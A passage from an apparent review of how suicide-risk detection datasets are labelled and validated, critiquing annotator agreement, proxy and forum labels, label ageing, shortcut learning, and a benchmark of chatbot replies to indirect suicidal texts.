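|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shing and colleagues, experts | Four suicide-risk specialists | User | 245 | Alpha 0.81 |
| Shing and colleagues, crowd | Paid online workers | User | 865 | Alpha 0.55 |
| *Knowledge-aware assessment of severity of suicide risk for early intervention* | Four psychiatrists | User | 500 | 0.79 pairwise, 0.73 group |
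| Yang and colleagues | One computer science lecturer, four students | Post | Not stated | Fleiss' kappa 0.56 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Three people with a knowledge of psychology | Post | 4,384 | Fleiss' kappa 0.72 |
| Chen and colleagues | One from psychology, one from computing | Meme | 900 | Cohen's kappa 0.65 (severity) |
| Byun and colleagues | Clinicians | Post | 180 | Mean kappa 0.63, mean AC1 0.96 (last round) |
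| Chancellor and colleagues | Two public health and mental health raters | Post | 20 to 40 | AC1 0.57 to 1.00, by item |

Much of the gap in the last column between specialists (0.81) and computer science students (0.56) could come from the choice of measure. Fleiss' kappa gives no credit for near misses, and the two pairs of specialists scored 0.57 on an exact-match measure. The scores are also hard to rank because the annotators judged different material and used different scales. An annotator has more to go on with five posts by one user than with a meme, and two annotators have more ways to disagree over six levels than over two.

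Agreement depends as much on which posts are chosen. Nikmehr, Bilbao-Jayo and Almeida (2026), in *Beyond text*, report a kappa of 0.95, higher than any overall kappa in the table. Their two annotators only had to decide whether a post was suicidal, and the researchers had found all 176 posts by searching for 25 phrases, most of them explicit. They acknowledge that such a search may miss indirect and metaphorical language. Kappa can therefore be high because a dataset contains little of the language on which people disagree.

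### A comparison of Turkish and English labels

Dzafic, Kavut and Bayram (2025), in *Rethinking Suicidal Ideation Detection*, examined the labeling of one new dataset and three existing ones. They built the new one from 7,874 posts on Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site. Two researchers sorted the posts into four categories: suicidal thoughts, suicidal thoughts combined with discouragement of others, opposition to suicide, and everything else. They chose the same category for only 54% of posts, a rate the team considered too low. On the simpler question of whether a post contained suicidal ideation, they agreed for 83% of posts.

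The team settled the disagreements in two ways. For 2,305 posts, the two researchers agreed on whether ideation was present but chose different categories. ChatGPT and Gemini also labelled these posts, and a category became final if a model and a researcher both chose it. For the 380 posts without a match, the team randomly chose one of the two researchers' labels. For the 1,335 posts where the researchers disagreed on whether ideation was present, a human expert chose the label, which matched neither researcher's in 231 cases. As a result, about 68% of the posts have a final label that two people chose. The other labels rest on one person's choice, which a language model matched in most cases.

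Dzafic and colleagues nevertheless call the dataset a gold standard. In support, they note that 301 of the 311 authors with several posts received the same label each time. This is good evidence of consistency, but annotators who misread a person's style the same way every time would be just as consistent. The team also ran four ready-made Turkish sentiment and emotion models on the posts, and the results did not separate suicidal posts from the others. They blame the models because they trust the labels. The outputs of the two sentiment models correlated at only 0.10, so those models could not have served as a check on the labels anyway.

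Dzafic and colleagues tested two publicly available suicide classifiers on English Reddit data. Both had an F1 of 0.97 and an AUC of 0.995 on a dataset that labelled each post only by the forum it came from. On posts by the 500 users whom psychiatrists had labelled in 2019, the classifiers' AUCs were 0.57 and 0.56, barely better than guessing, even though one had been trained on those posts. The researchers conclude that the classifiers had learned to recognise forums rather than suicidal ideation.

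That is plausible, but the labels weaken the comparison. The psychiatrists labelled users, and in the study's counts each of the 500 users has exactly one label, so the 9,127 posts seem to have inherited their authors' labels. If a user with suicidal ideation also wrote a harmless post, a classifier that identified it as harmless would be marked wrong. This mismatch probably accounts for some of the drop in AUC, but the experiment cannot show how much.

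### From several votes to one label

Most projects turn disagreement into a single label. Zheng and colleagues used a majority vote for the posts that all three annotators had read. Chen and colleagues had a third annotator decide between the other two. Shing and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates both the most likely true labels and how reliable each annotator is. The model estimates reliability only by comparing annotators' ratings with one another, so someone who notices hints that the others miss may look unreliable.

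A calculation shows how voting and discarding can affect cases that use indirect language. Suppose that 1,000 true cases use direct language and 1,000 use indirect. Each of three annotators recognises 90% of the direct cases and 40% of the indirect ones, and their errors are independent.

| | Labelled as case | Labelled as non-case | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, majority vote | 972 | 28 | 0 |
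| Indirect, majority vote | 352 | 648 | 0 |
| Direct, unanimous only | 729 | 1 | 270 |
| Indirect, unanimous only | 64 | 216 | 720 |

Majority voting produces better labels than a single annotator for direct language but slightly worse ones for indirect language, because most readers miss the hint. If researchers keep only posts that all annotators label the same way, they lose 72% of the indirect cases, and over three-quarters of those that remain have the wrong label. A classifier trained on the remaining posts has few indirect cases to learn from and learns to label most of them harmless. Researchers would miss these problems if they filtered the test set in the same way.

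Annotation projects discard a good deal of data. Nikmehr and colleagues excluded posts whose intent the annotators could not infer, as well as the four on which they disagreed. Gaur and colleagues (2021) left out the 52 users with the Indicator label. In Wang and colleagues' Chinese chat data, requiring unanimity would have kept only 11% of the items labelled as ideation. Guidelines can have a similar effect without removing any posts. Byun and colleagues told annotators to assign a crisis label only when the signs were clear, so posts with ambiguous hints are grouped with those that show no crisis.

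Byun and colleagues also provide a rare comparison of the two policies, using votes from language models rather than people. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled 4,287 training posts. The team trained three open models twice, once on the 4,181 posts where at least two of the labelling models agreed and once on the 3,058 where all three did. Requiring unanimity removed 12% of the "no crisis" labels, but 32% of those for passive ideation and 38% of those for active ideation. Active ideation lost more than passive, so the loss was not confined to indirect language. Some of the loss may come from posts with several labels, because the labelling models had to agree on the whole set of labels for a post.

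All three open models had a higher macro F1 and found a larger share of cases per category when their training data included the disputed posts. Macro F1 rose by only 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points, and the larger dataset had over 1,000 more posts, which could explain the gains. Still, the results don't support removing difficult examples to get cleaner labels. On the stricter measure of getting every label right, the smallest model scored 1.7 points higher with unanimous data.

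Soft labels avoid the choice by keeping the spread of votes. Suppose that three of five annotators choose Indicator for a post and two choose Ideation. The soft label is 0.6 for Indicator and 0.4 for Ideation, and the loss for the post becomes

loss = −0.6 log *p*(Indicator) − 0.4 log *p*(Ideation).

This loss is lowest when the model gives the same probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. With a majority label, it is lowest when the model gives Indicator a probability of 1. If an operator wants to respond gently to anyone whose predicted chance of ideation is at least 30%, a model trained on the soft label would lead them to reach this author, but one trained on the majority label might not.

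Soft labels require several votes per post. RSD-15K has only one vote for 70% of its posts, and most of CRADLE Bench also has only one. Estimates from small groups are also rough. With five annotators, a share of 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.22. Researchers could at least keep the votes they collect, and Nikmehr and colleagues recommend that future projects preserve the labels from before any discussion. A soft label still describes how annotators read a post rather than the author's actual risk.

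### When annotators share an error

If two annotators applied the Cup's rule perfectly, kappa would be 1, yet they would give the lowest-risk label to everyone who hinted at suicidal thoughts without mentioning suicide. Training can spread such errors. Annotators who must match an expert's labels 95% of the time before they start will learn the expert's blind spots as well as the expert's skill, and both will raise agreement.

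Byun and colleagues had a psychologist review 131 of their 600 test posts because GPT and Claude had given different labels from the human annotator. This review can catch careless mistakes, but it would not have covered posts where the annotator and both models missed the same hint. It may also favour GPT-5 and Claude in the benchmark's results, since the psychologist could correct labels that disagreed with theirs but had no similar prompt to check labels that agreed.

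According to the protocol for the study of health professionals, earlier research found that trained clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. The review *Suicidal Ideation Detection* notes that text researchers have little evidence of later acts to confirm their labels, so they rely on annotation rules set in advance.

*Assessing the Representation of Suicidal Ideation in Social Media Datasets* compares labelled posts with suicide notes in two languages. Posts with expert labels had limited overlap with the notes, and posts with automatic labels diverged much further. The paper suggests that social media captures different stages or forms of suicidal ideation than the notes do, so the expert labels may still be correct. Measures of agreement could not have revealed this gap, because they only compare annotators with one another.

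## How well labels match the author's condition and later acts

Annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong about the author. To test whether a label matches what the author feels, intends or later does, researchers need information that the annotators did not have. They can examine the author, ask about suicidal thoughts, or track the author's later behavior. Only another reader can check whether a label matches what the text says.

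| Outside standard | Feelings | Intentions | Later acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical diagnosis | In part, since a diagnosis describes a longer period than the moment of writing | No | No |
| Questionnaire on suicidal thoughts | Yes, if the answers are truthful | Yes, if it asks about intent or plans | No |
| Attempt dated by the author or a relative | No | At the time of the attempt, not of writing | Yes |
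| Hospital record or death register | No | Only if it separates suicidal acts from other self-harm | Yes |

### Proxy labels tested on diagnosed patients

The most direct test of proxy labels concerns schizophrenia, not suicide. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained classifiers on three proxy labels that earlier researchers had used:

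- Affiliation: 861 Twitter users counted as having schizophrenia because they followed a support organisation for people with the illness and their carers.
- Self-report: 412 users counted because they had tweeted that they had the diagnosis.
- Appraised self-report: 153 users counted because two psychiatrists judged such a statement genuine after reading it with the ten posts before it and the ten after it.

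The team chose comparison users for each group from a random sample of Twitter users, matching them on number of posts, followers and accounts followed. The classifiers used the frequencies of common words and phrases, along with word categories from a psychological dictionary.

The outside test used Facebook or Twitter archives donated by 88 patients, whom clinicians had diagnosed through structured interviews, and 55 healthy volunteers. The team trained a fourth classifier on data from 68 of the patients and 46 of the volunteers, then tested all four classifiers on the remaining 20 patients and 9 volunteers.

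| Training label | Cases and comparison users | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on the test group | Patients flagged (of 20) | Volunteers flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | 861 and 539 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Self-report | 412 and 345 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Appraised self-report | 153 and 107 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 68 and 46 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

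The affiliation classifier had the highest AUC on data like its training data and the lowest on patients. Because most of the 29 people in the test group were patients, flagging everyone would have given an F1 of 0.82. The classifier trained on patients scored 0.80, and the one trained on appraised self-reports scored 0.70. The proxies therefore look better on F1 than on AUC.

With an AUC of 0.20, the affiliation classifier did much worse than guessing, scoring the healthy volunteer above the patient in four of every five pairs. It had learned to treat terms such as "mental health" and "stigma" as signs of schizophrenia and swearing as a sign against it. Those cues may separate followers of a support organisation from other Twitter users, but the followers probably include carers, professionals and campaigners. The classifier labelled a volunteer who joked about being mentally ill as a case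 and a patient who swore a lot as healthy. The appraised self-report classifier missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies.

Ernala and colleagues give two main reasons for the fall. First, the labels had poor validity because the proxies captured interest in the illness, or openness about it, rather than the illness itself. Even the psychiatrists who appraised the self-reports had no clinical history for the author and could not speak to anyone who knew them. Second, the patients and proxy users were different kinds of people. The patients were in treatment and mostly had private accounts, whereas the proxy users posted in public, and some may have exaggerated or diagnosed themselves.

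Another possible reason is the change of platform. The proxy data came from Twitter, but 99% of the posts in the patient data came from Facebook, and classifiers often lose accuracy on a new platform. The team argued that the two platforms were equivalent because word vectors, which represent words as lists of numbers, were similar for both. The similarity was 0.98 for patients but only 0.84 for volunteers. Yet when a comparable calculation gave 0.91 for affiliation users and patients, the team took it as evidence of a shift in the data. The classifier trained on patients also had an advantage because it learned from people recruited in the same way as the test group.

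With 29 people in the test, each AUC has a standard error of roughly 0.1. Chance could explain the difference between 0.38 and 0.51, but not a fall from 0.95 to 0.20. A classifier can therefore score high against a proxy label and still fail completely on patients, but the experiment cannot show how much of the failure came from the label and how much from the change of platform and population.

A classifier of suicidal ideation called SAIPH did better in a similar test. It combines scores for psychological states, estimated from a person's tweets. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 studies, two of which used SAIPH. Its AUC was 0.88 on a separate test set labelled by annotators, and 0.80 for more severe ideation when compared with the survey answers of 159 students and 307 adults. So a model that agrees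 with annotators' labels can also agree with what people say about themselves. SAIPH was worse at tracking short-term changes in ideation, with a correlation of only 0.27.

### How often researchers check their labels

Few research teams have tested how well labels match the author's condition or later acts. Chancellor and De Choudhury (2020), in *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media*, reviewed 75 studies published between 2013 and 2018, 22 of them on suicidality. They counted how many studies used each source of labels for positive cases, and many studies used more than one.

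| Source of the label | Studies |
|---|---|
| Human assessment, mostly of posts | 27 |
| Membership of a community or network | 25 |
| Self-disclosure | 17 |
| Screening questionnaire | 14 |
| Keywords | 10 |
| Labels from earlier research | 9 |
| News reports of a suicide | 2 |
| Diagnostic codes in medical records | 1 |

At most 17 of the 75 studies used a questionnaire, a news report or a medical record, though the human assessments also included at least one set of clinical interviews. In 33 studies, the researchers accepted the first label without further checks. Most of the others combined two sources, often by having someone read the posts found by a keyword search. That reader can judge whether "I was diagnosed with depression" sounds sincere, but only from the text. Chancellor and De Choudhury found no study that discussed which source suited the condition being studied or how many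 sources would be enough.

The labels for non-cases were often weaker still. Researchers used random platform users as non-cases in 23 studies and people who had not disclosed a condition in 22. Someone who is suicidal but never mentions it would count as a non-case under either rule, so a classifier could learn to treat silence or hints as signs of safety.

Later reviews give only limited signs of improvement. In *AI for Analyzing Mental Health Disorders Among Social Media Users*, which covers research up to 2024, Owen, Lynham and colleagues still ask for larger datasets with exact dates of diagnosis, and suggest that platforms invite users to donate their data. One dataset they list has nearly 50,000 Reddit users who stated a diagnosis, and another has 80 users who filled in a depression questionnaire. But they selected studies mainly for using self-disclosed diagnoses, so their review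 cannot show whether better labels have become more common.

In 8 of the 18 studies that García-Martínez and colleagues reviewed, participants answered questions about suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Annotators supplied the labels in another five, and the remaining five reused existing labels. The share with questionnaires, 44%, is far above the 19% in the earlier review. But the newer review excluded studies with no explanation of how suicide risk was assessed, as well as conference papers, where computer scientists usually publish. These exclusions must account for some of the apparent improvement. None of the 18 studies used a recorded attempt or death as its outcome, and none had a low risk of bias.

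Seven of the eight studies labelled with participants' own answers reported an AUC, with values from 0.61 to 0.87. Four of the other ten studies reported AUCs from 0.88 to 0.995. The studies also differed in how they chose their non-cases and tested their models, so the labels may account for only part of the difference. Still, the studies that asked participants give little support for expecting an AUC of 0.95 when a classifier predicts what authors feel.

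### When the label is older than the text

A label can be right when a researcher assigns it and wrong a few years later. Harrigian and Dredze (2022) examined this problem in *Then and Now*, using a popular Twitter dataset from 2015. The dataset included 477 people who had disclosed a depression diagnosis and 872 randomly chosen people of similar estimated age and gender. Researchers commonly treat such a diagnosis as a permanent trait and apply it to all of the person's posts.

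Harrigian and Dredze collected newer tweets from as many of the accounts as they could find and divided the tweets into three periods. One of them then read up to 30 tweets per person from each period, choosing those that had most raised a classifier's estimate of depression. The coder looked for the symptoms that psychiatrists use in diagnosis and counted any explicit disclosure as strong evidence.

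| Period | People with a depression label whose tweets the coder read | At least some evidence of depression | Strong evidence | AUC of a classifier trained and tested in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 215 | 76% | 63% | 0.71 |
| 2015–2018 | 107 | 46% | 26% | 0.66 |
| 2018–2021 | 79 | 39% | 20% | 0.68 |

By the last period, most of the people labelled as depressed showed no clear sign of it in the tweets the coder read. Some may have recovered, but others may have stopped writing about it. The study tested whether the text still supported the label, not how the author felt. The first figure is likely to be high because people entered the dataset by tweeting about a diagnosis, and those tweets counted as strong evidence. Two further annotators coded a sample and agreed only moderately with the main coder and with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.44 for the four-way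 judgement.

The visible signs of depression fell by half, but the AUC fell much less. It should have fallen further if the classifiers had relied on those signs. Harrigian and Dredze suspect that the classifiers partly recognised the kind of person who discloses a diagnosis publicly. In the labelled group, the coder often found arguments with other users and frank talk about sex, drugs and family conflict. These habits may last longer than an episode of depression. A classifier that relies on them would tend to miss depressed people who are reserved.

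Training on newer tweets did not improve performance. On the newest tweets, a classifier trained on the oldest ones had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.68 for one trained on tweets from the same recent years. Updating a model with new posts while keeping the old labels may therefore not improve it. Some comparison users were also labeled incorrectly. In the first period, 3 of the 83 whose tweets the coder read showed strong evidence of depression.

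Labels for suicidal ideation probably go out of date faster than diagnoses, because suicidal thoughts can change within days or hours. An answer about suicidal thoughts may be out of date by the following week, while a diagnosis may still be informative a year later. Some labelling rules explicitly allow outdated evidence, such as Li and Zhao's rule, which counts any past attempt.

### Facebook posts and questionnaire answers

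Researchers can ask authors how they feel instead of guessing from their text. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020), in *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*, recruited American adults through a site for paid online tasks. The participants completed a questionnaire version of the C-SSRS and gave access to their last 12 months of Facebook posts. After removing people who failed attention checks or had posted fewer than ten times, the team had 83,292 posts by 1,002 people. Of these, 361 (36%) reported at least passive ideation. The team classified 132 of the 361 (13% of the sample) as high risk because they reported a method, an intention or a plan.

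The team trained two kinds of model. The simpler one predicted the questionnaire result directly from a person's posts. The other also learned to predict the person's personality traits, loneliness, worry, depression and anxiety, which participants had reported on other questionnaires. In the test, both models received only the posts.

| Model | AUC, at least passive ideation | AUC, high risk |
|---|---|---|
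| Posts to suicide risk | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Posts to other traits and symptoms, then suicide risk | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The first column compares labels with feelings, and the second compares them with something closer to intentions. The second model may have had a lower AUC for high risk because the non-cases in the second column include people with passive ideation, who are harder to distinguish from people with a plan than people with no suicidal thoughts are. The lower AUC therefore doesn't prove that posts reveal less about intentions.

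The 33 at-risk people whom the better model correctly identified rarely wrote about suicide. Ophir and colleagues searched their posts for forms of three words related to death and found 72 uses, only one of which was in a message directly about suicide. Most were everyday exaggerations about things like back pain. Annotators who read these posts would probably have labelled nearly all 33 people as safe, and a classifier trained on those labels would have learned to miss them.

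This result is good evidence that text can carry information about suicidal ideation without stating it, but it doesn't show that the model understood hints. The words most typical of the correctly identified at-risk group were swear words and words about distress, illness and pain, while the other group wrote more about family, celebrations and religion. These are signs of a hard or a happy life, and many people with hard lives are not suicidal. The at-risk group was also about four years younger on average and had lower incomes, so the model may have picked up some signs of age and income.

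Label ageing also affects this study, because the team applied one set of survey answers to as much as a year of earlier posts. If someone became suicidal a week before the survey, up to 51 weeks of their posts would be mislabelled. Such errors may have lowered the AUC, so surveying people more often could reveal a closer link between their posts and feelings.

### Donated tweets from before a suicide attempt

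To test labels against what authors later did, researchers need text written before a known suicide attempt. CLPsych, an academic workshop on language and clinical psychology, ran a competition with such data in 2021. People had donated their own posts for research and reported the dates of any suicide attempts, and bereaved relatives had donated the posts of people who had died. *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment* (MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues, 2021) describes how the teams worked on a closed computer system so that the posts could not leave it.

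The source data covered 3,631 people, and 1,613 of them had attempted suicide. Only 250 of them had a dated attempt, earlier tweets and the details needed to match them with someone else. Of these, 68 had tweeted in the 30 days before the attempt and 97 in the six months before it. The organisers paired each person with someone of the same gender and similar age who had not attempted suicide, had tweeted about as often, and had tweets from the same dates. They kept 22 people for the 30-day test and 30 for the six-month test.

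| | 30 days before | Six months before |
|---|---|---|
| People with an attempt | 68 | 97 |
| People in the test, including pairs | 22 | 30 |
| Baseline: word counts, F1 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Baseline: word counts, AUC | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Best F1 among 15 entries | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Best AUC among 15 entries | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The best six-month entry found 11 of the 15 people who had made an attempt and wrongly flagged one of the other 15. It used psychological word categories, with starting assumptions from earlier research on depression. In the 30-day test, only one entry had a higher F1 than the baseline, and six of the 15 entries had an AUC below 0.5. With tests this small, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.1, and the best of 15 entries will score well partly by luck.

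An earlier study by Coppersmith and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.89 with 30 days of tweets and 0.93 with six months. It included 418 people who had attempted suicide, which gave its models more training data. But some were included because they had said publicly that they had made an attempt. The study therefore mixed donated outcomes with a proxy label, and the higher scores may partly reflect the habits of people who disclose attempts publicly.

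Some people's posts contained little that readers or models could use to judge risk. For one person in the six-month test who had made an attempt, most entries predicted with high confidence that there had been no attempt, yet three ranked that person first or second for risk. The posts may have contained a sign that most models missed, or the three high rankings may have been chance.

This design comes closest to testing a label against later acts using an author's own words. But the organisers could select tweets from the 30 days before an attempt only because they already knew its date, whereas an operator has to decide every day without knowing whether an attempt will follow in the next month. Half of the people in the test had made an attempt, so the scores don't measure precision at a realistic base rate. Most participants were women under 30. The lists for the two tasks include only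 32 men in total, and many of them may appear on both lists.

### Hospital records and deaths

Health services record self-harm and deaths for far larger groups. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the pooled AUC was 0.69 for suicide and 0.80 for self-harm. In studies that compared selected cases with selected non-cases, the AUC for self-harm was 0.93, and recall was 82%, compared with 46% in the whole-group studies. Much of a high score can therefore come from which people a study compares, even when the outcome is an actual event.

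Most of these models used health records, and those that used text generally drew on clinical notes, so the results do not test labels on posts or chats. They still suggest how hard prediction is, because an annotator who reads a single post usually has much less information about its author than these models used. An annotator's "high risk" label should not count as a forecast of suicide.

Recorded outcomes also contain errors. Spittal and colleagues judged that 31 of the 53 studies gave too little information to tell whether their method of determining the outcome was biased. Hospital records miss people who harm themselves and never seek treatment. If a classifier correctly flagged such a person, the evaluation would count the flag as a false alarm.

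Self-harm is also a broader category than attempted suicide, because some people hurt themselves with no wish to die. Wen, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?*, pooled 12 studies of such self-injury, with 33,366 participants in total, and found an AUC of 0.83 for models that combine several algorithms. This is close to the 0.80 for hospital-treated self-harm, but the two figures are for different acts, and neither shows that a model can recognise an intention to die.

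### When people deny suicidal thoughts

Asking people directly is also an imperfect standard. In *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide*, Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs (2003) reviewed the charts of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or immediately after leaving it. 78% had denied having suicidal thoughts the last time staff recorded what they said about them. Checking for past attempts would also have missed many of these patients, since only 37 of the 76 had ever made one.

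Some patients may have hidden their thoughts, while others may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later. The charts do not show which happened, so a "no ideation" label could have been wrong from the start or correct when recorded but soon out of date. The figure may also overstate how often suicidal people deny their thoughts. Patients who admit to them usually receive closer observation, which may prevent some deaths and so increase the share of the dead who had denied such thoughts. Because the review included only patients who died, it cannot show that denial is a warning sign, and most patients who deny suicidal thoughts may well be telling the truth.

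Clinicians sometimes have evidence beyond what a patient tells them. Berman's *Risk factors proximate to suicide and suicide risk assessment* studied 157 patients who died by suicide, comparing those who had denied suicidal thoughts when last asked with those who had reported them. Clinicians had noted anxiety or agitation in most of the 157 during their last 30 days, and most had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. These signs are also common among patients who survive, so they can prompt a closer look but cannot establish what someone feels.

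Denial can make a text classifier's score too high or too low. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have suicidal ideation, and 60 of them report it on a questionnaire while 40 deny it. People who hide their thoughts from a questionnaire may also write about them less openly, so suppose the classifier finds 80% of those who report ideation but only 30% of those who deny it.

| | Report ideation | Have ideation but deny it | No ideation |
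|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 12 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 28 | 810 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 900 |

Scored against the questionnaire, the classifier has a recall of 48/60 (80%) and a precision of 48/150 (32%). Its true recall is only 60/100 (60%), because 28 of the people it missed had denied their suicidal thoughts on the questionnaire. Its true precision is 60/150 (40%), because 12 of its apparent false alarms were correct. If the team retrained the classifier on the questionnaire answers, it would learn not to flag people who write like the 40 who denied their thoughts, and its score against the questionnaire could rise as it did so.

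## What high scores within one data source rest on

Most researchers test a classifier only on held-out posts from the collection they trained it on. F1 scores above 0.95 are common in such tests, but a model can reach them by learning patterns that come from how the researchers assembled the collection.

### Posts from two forums

One popular collection has 231,998 Reddit posts, half from r/SuicideWatch and half from r/teenagers, a general forum. Every r/SuicideWatch post is labeled suicidal and every r/teenagers post non-suicidal. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, a BERT model trained on 80% of these posts had an F1 of 0.974 on a held-out 10%.

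People post in r/SuicideWatch for support in a crisis, while users of r/teenagers also write about school, games and jokes. A model could separate most of the posts by topic, or by each forum's slang and tone, without recognising suicidal ideation. Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but is not what the label is meant to capture. Labelling posts by forum also marks any r/teenagers post that hints at suicidal thoughts as non-suicidal.

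Post length is another possible shortcut. The paper's two-stage system accepts BERT's answer for short posts on which BERT is confident, and sends long or uncertain posts to a second stage. Of the 7,519 test posts it sent on, 80% came from r/SuicideWatch, compared with 36% of the 15,681 it did not. A rule that labeled every second-stage post suicidal and every other post safe would be right 69% of the time. BERT's uncertainty accounts for some of the difference between the two groups, but BERT made few errors on this data, so length probably accounts for much of it.

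Long posts are not a general sign of suicidal ideation. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) also took its suicidal posts from r/SuicideWatch, but drew its non-suicidal posts from forums on social anxiety, bipolar disorder, personal confessions and politics, among others. Its suicidal posts were shorter, averaging 851 characters against 1,053 for the non-suicidal posts. A model that had learned from the first collection to treat length as a warning sign would be misled by the second. Two people read every post in the second collection, which is an improvement on forum labels. But their rubric reserved the suicidal label for overt intention, past attempts and concrete planning, so it did not clearly cover hints.

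Researchers still use forum labels. Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, trained a system on 232,074 Reddit posts, probably from the same collection, and renamed the two labels "at-risk" and "control". They defend the labels on the grounds that suicidal ideation is a diagnostic criterion for major depression, and that the posts labelled suicidal contain language earlier research has linked to depression, such as absolute words, self-reference and hopelessness. They also argue that the system gives a risk score for a clinician to follow up rather than a diagnosis.

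The first argument supports treating suicidal ideation as a sign of depression, but it doesn't establish that people who post in a given forum have suicidal ideation. The second is weak because a forum for people in crisis would contain more hopeless language than a general forum even if the model had learned only the topic. The third concerns how people should use the score and doesn't affect whether the label is right. Karthiga and colleagues also interpret the greater length of at-risk posts as rumination and their infrequent use of emojis as emotional withdrawal, but both could equally be conventions of a support forum.

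Karthiga and colleagues' system had an F1 of 0.914, with each user's posts kept on one side of the train-test split. Its advantage over BERT is harder to trust. On a test set divided equally between the two labels, BERT's listed precision of 0.74 and recall of 0.85 would give an accuracy of 0.78, not the listed 0.88. The system's F1 was 0.882 on 3,900 posts from a second collection, but Karthiga and colleagues acknowledge that those posts also came from Reddit and had labels based on community membership.

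Dzafic and colleagues found that two classifiers with an F1 of 0.97 on forum labels were close to guessing on psychiatrists' labels, which fits the same explanation. *The Divergence Hypothesis* (2026) proposes measuring how far a dataset's labels reward single-word shortcuts before trying to build a better classifier. A simple version of that check would train one model on post length alone and another on a list of topics. If their scores came close to BERT's, BERT's score would be poor evidence that it had learned anything more.

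### Indirect texts written by a language model

The r/SuicideWatch posts are mostly direct, so even a fair score on them would be weak evidence of how well a classifier detects hints. Li and colleagues built DeepSuiMind, the machine-written texts described at the start, to test indirect language separately. They took three themes from the Death/Suicide Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people link themselves with death or with life. The themes were a speaker who identifies with death, one who sees life as belonging to other people, and one who sees their own feelings in someone else's death. They combined each theme with one of ten distorted patterns of thinking, such as judging oneself a complete failure after one mistake, and with a source of stress such as debt or bereavement. GPT-4 then turned the combination into an everyday monologue. For part of the data, the researchers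 also gave GPT-4 real Reddit posts as a guide.

The psychological theory gives the texts a clear rationale, but the association test measures reaction times, and a link between reaction times and suicide risk does not show that suicidal people write like these monologues. Li and colleagues compared their texts with 1,200 r/SuicideWatch posts and found similar word lengths, sentence lengths and emotional tone. The synthetic texts were longer (1,746 characters versus 1,225) and used "I" and "me" somewhat less. The similar averages make the texts plausible as English prose but do not show that they express hidden suicidal ideation.

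The size of the dataset and the account of who checked it differ between versions. An earlier version had 1,308 texts that two annotators agreed on. The version Li and colleagues published in November 2025 has 1,200, and the two-stage paper used 1,605. In the fuller account of the 1,200 texts, two raters with a background in clinical psychology examined 40 samples and found implicit suicidal ideation in all of them. However, the rating form introduced each text as a message from a person with suicidal tendencies, so their agreement is weak evidence that a reader without that information would also find suicidal ideation in the texts.

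The researchers sent the texts to eight chatbots and had GPT-4 judge the replies. A reply counted as suitable only if it accepted the person's emotions, did not deepen their distress, addressed their situation, avoided encouraging reliance on AI, and clearly encouraged them to seek help from professionals or people they knew. For comparison, the researchers used 309 real r/SuicideWatch posts with direct language. They also repeated the test with a note to the chatbot that the person seemed to be going through something difficult. The table gives the percentage of suitable replies for five of the eight chatbots.

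| Chatbot | Indirect texts | Indirect texts, with note | Direct posts | Direct posts, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78 | 92 | 93 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52 | 62 | 96 | 97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31 | 56 | 42 | 55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | 49 | 31 | 59 |
| Llama-3-70B | 12 | 34 | 66 | 84 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to recognise implicit suicidal ideation, and that they respond better once the note alerts them. DeepSeek-R1's fall from 96% to 52% is large, but GPT-4 wrote the indirect texts and Reddit users wrote the direct ones, so some of the gap could come from differences in length, style or subject. A fairer comparison would have people rewrite each direct post as a hint, keeping everything else the same.

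The score also measures what a chatbot writes back, and a chatbot can recognise a hint yet give an unsuitable reply. For example, a warm, specific answer fails if it never suggests talking to anyone else. GPT-4o mini gave suitable replies to only 31% of the indirect texts, but when researchers in the two-stage paper asked it to classify texts from DeepSuiMind, it labelled 94% to 98% of them suicidal, depending on the prompt. The classification prompts described what to look for, and the two papers used different versions of the data. Even so, subtle hints probably aren't the main reason for GPT-4o mini's unsuitable replies, since it could identify nearly all of the texts when asked.

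The effect of the note is also ambiguous. For Llama-3-70B and GPT-3.5, it must also have changed how the chatbots write to someone in distress, not just helped them notice hidden distress, because it improved their replies to posts that state suicidal thoughts openly. Llama-3-70B's share of suitable replies rose by 18 points for these direct posts and 23 points for indirect texts, while GPT-3.5 improved more on direct posts. The note made little difference to how DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini replied to direct posts, where they had little room to improve.

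GPT-4 wrote the texts and scored the replies. On a sample of 40 replies, it agreed with each of two human raters about suitability more than the raters agreed with each other, which is some reassurance about the scoring. The chatbots are now old, so their percentages are little guide to current products. A more lasting weakness is that the dataset has no examples of people who are sad, tired or in debt but not suicidal, so a chatbot that urged every such person to contact a professional would still do well on this test.

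### A near-perfect score without negatives

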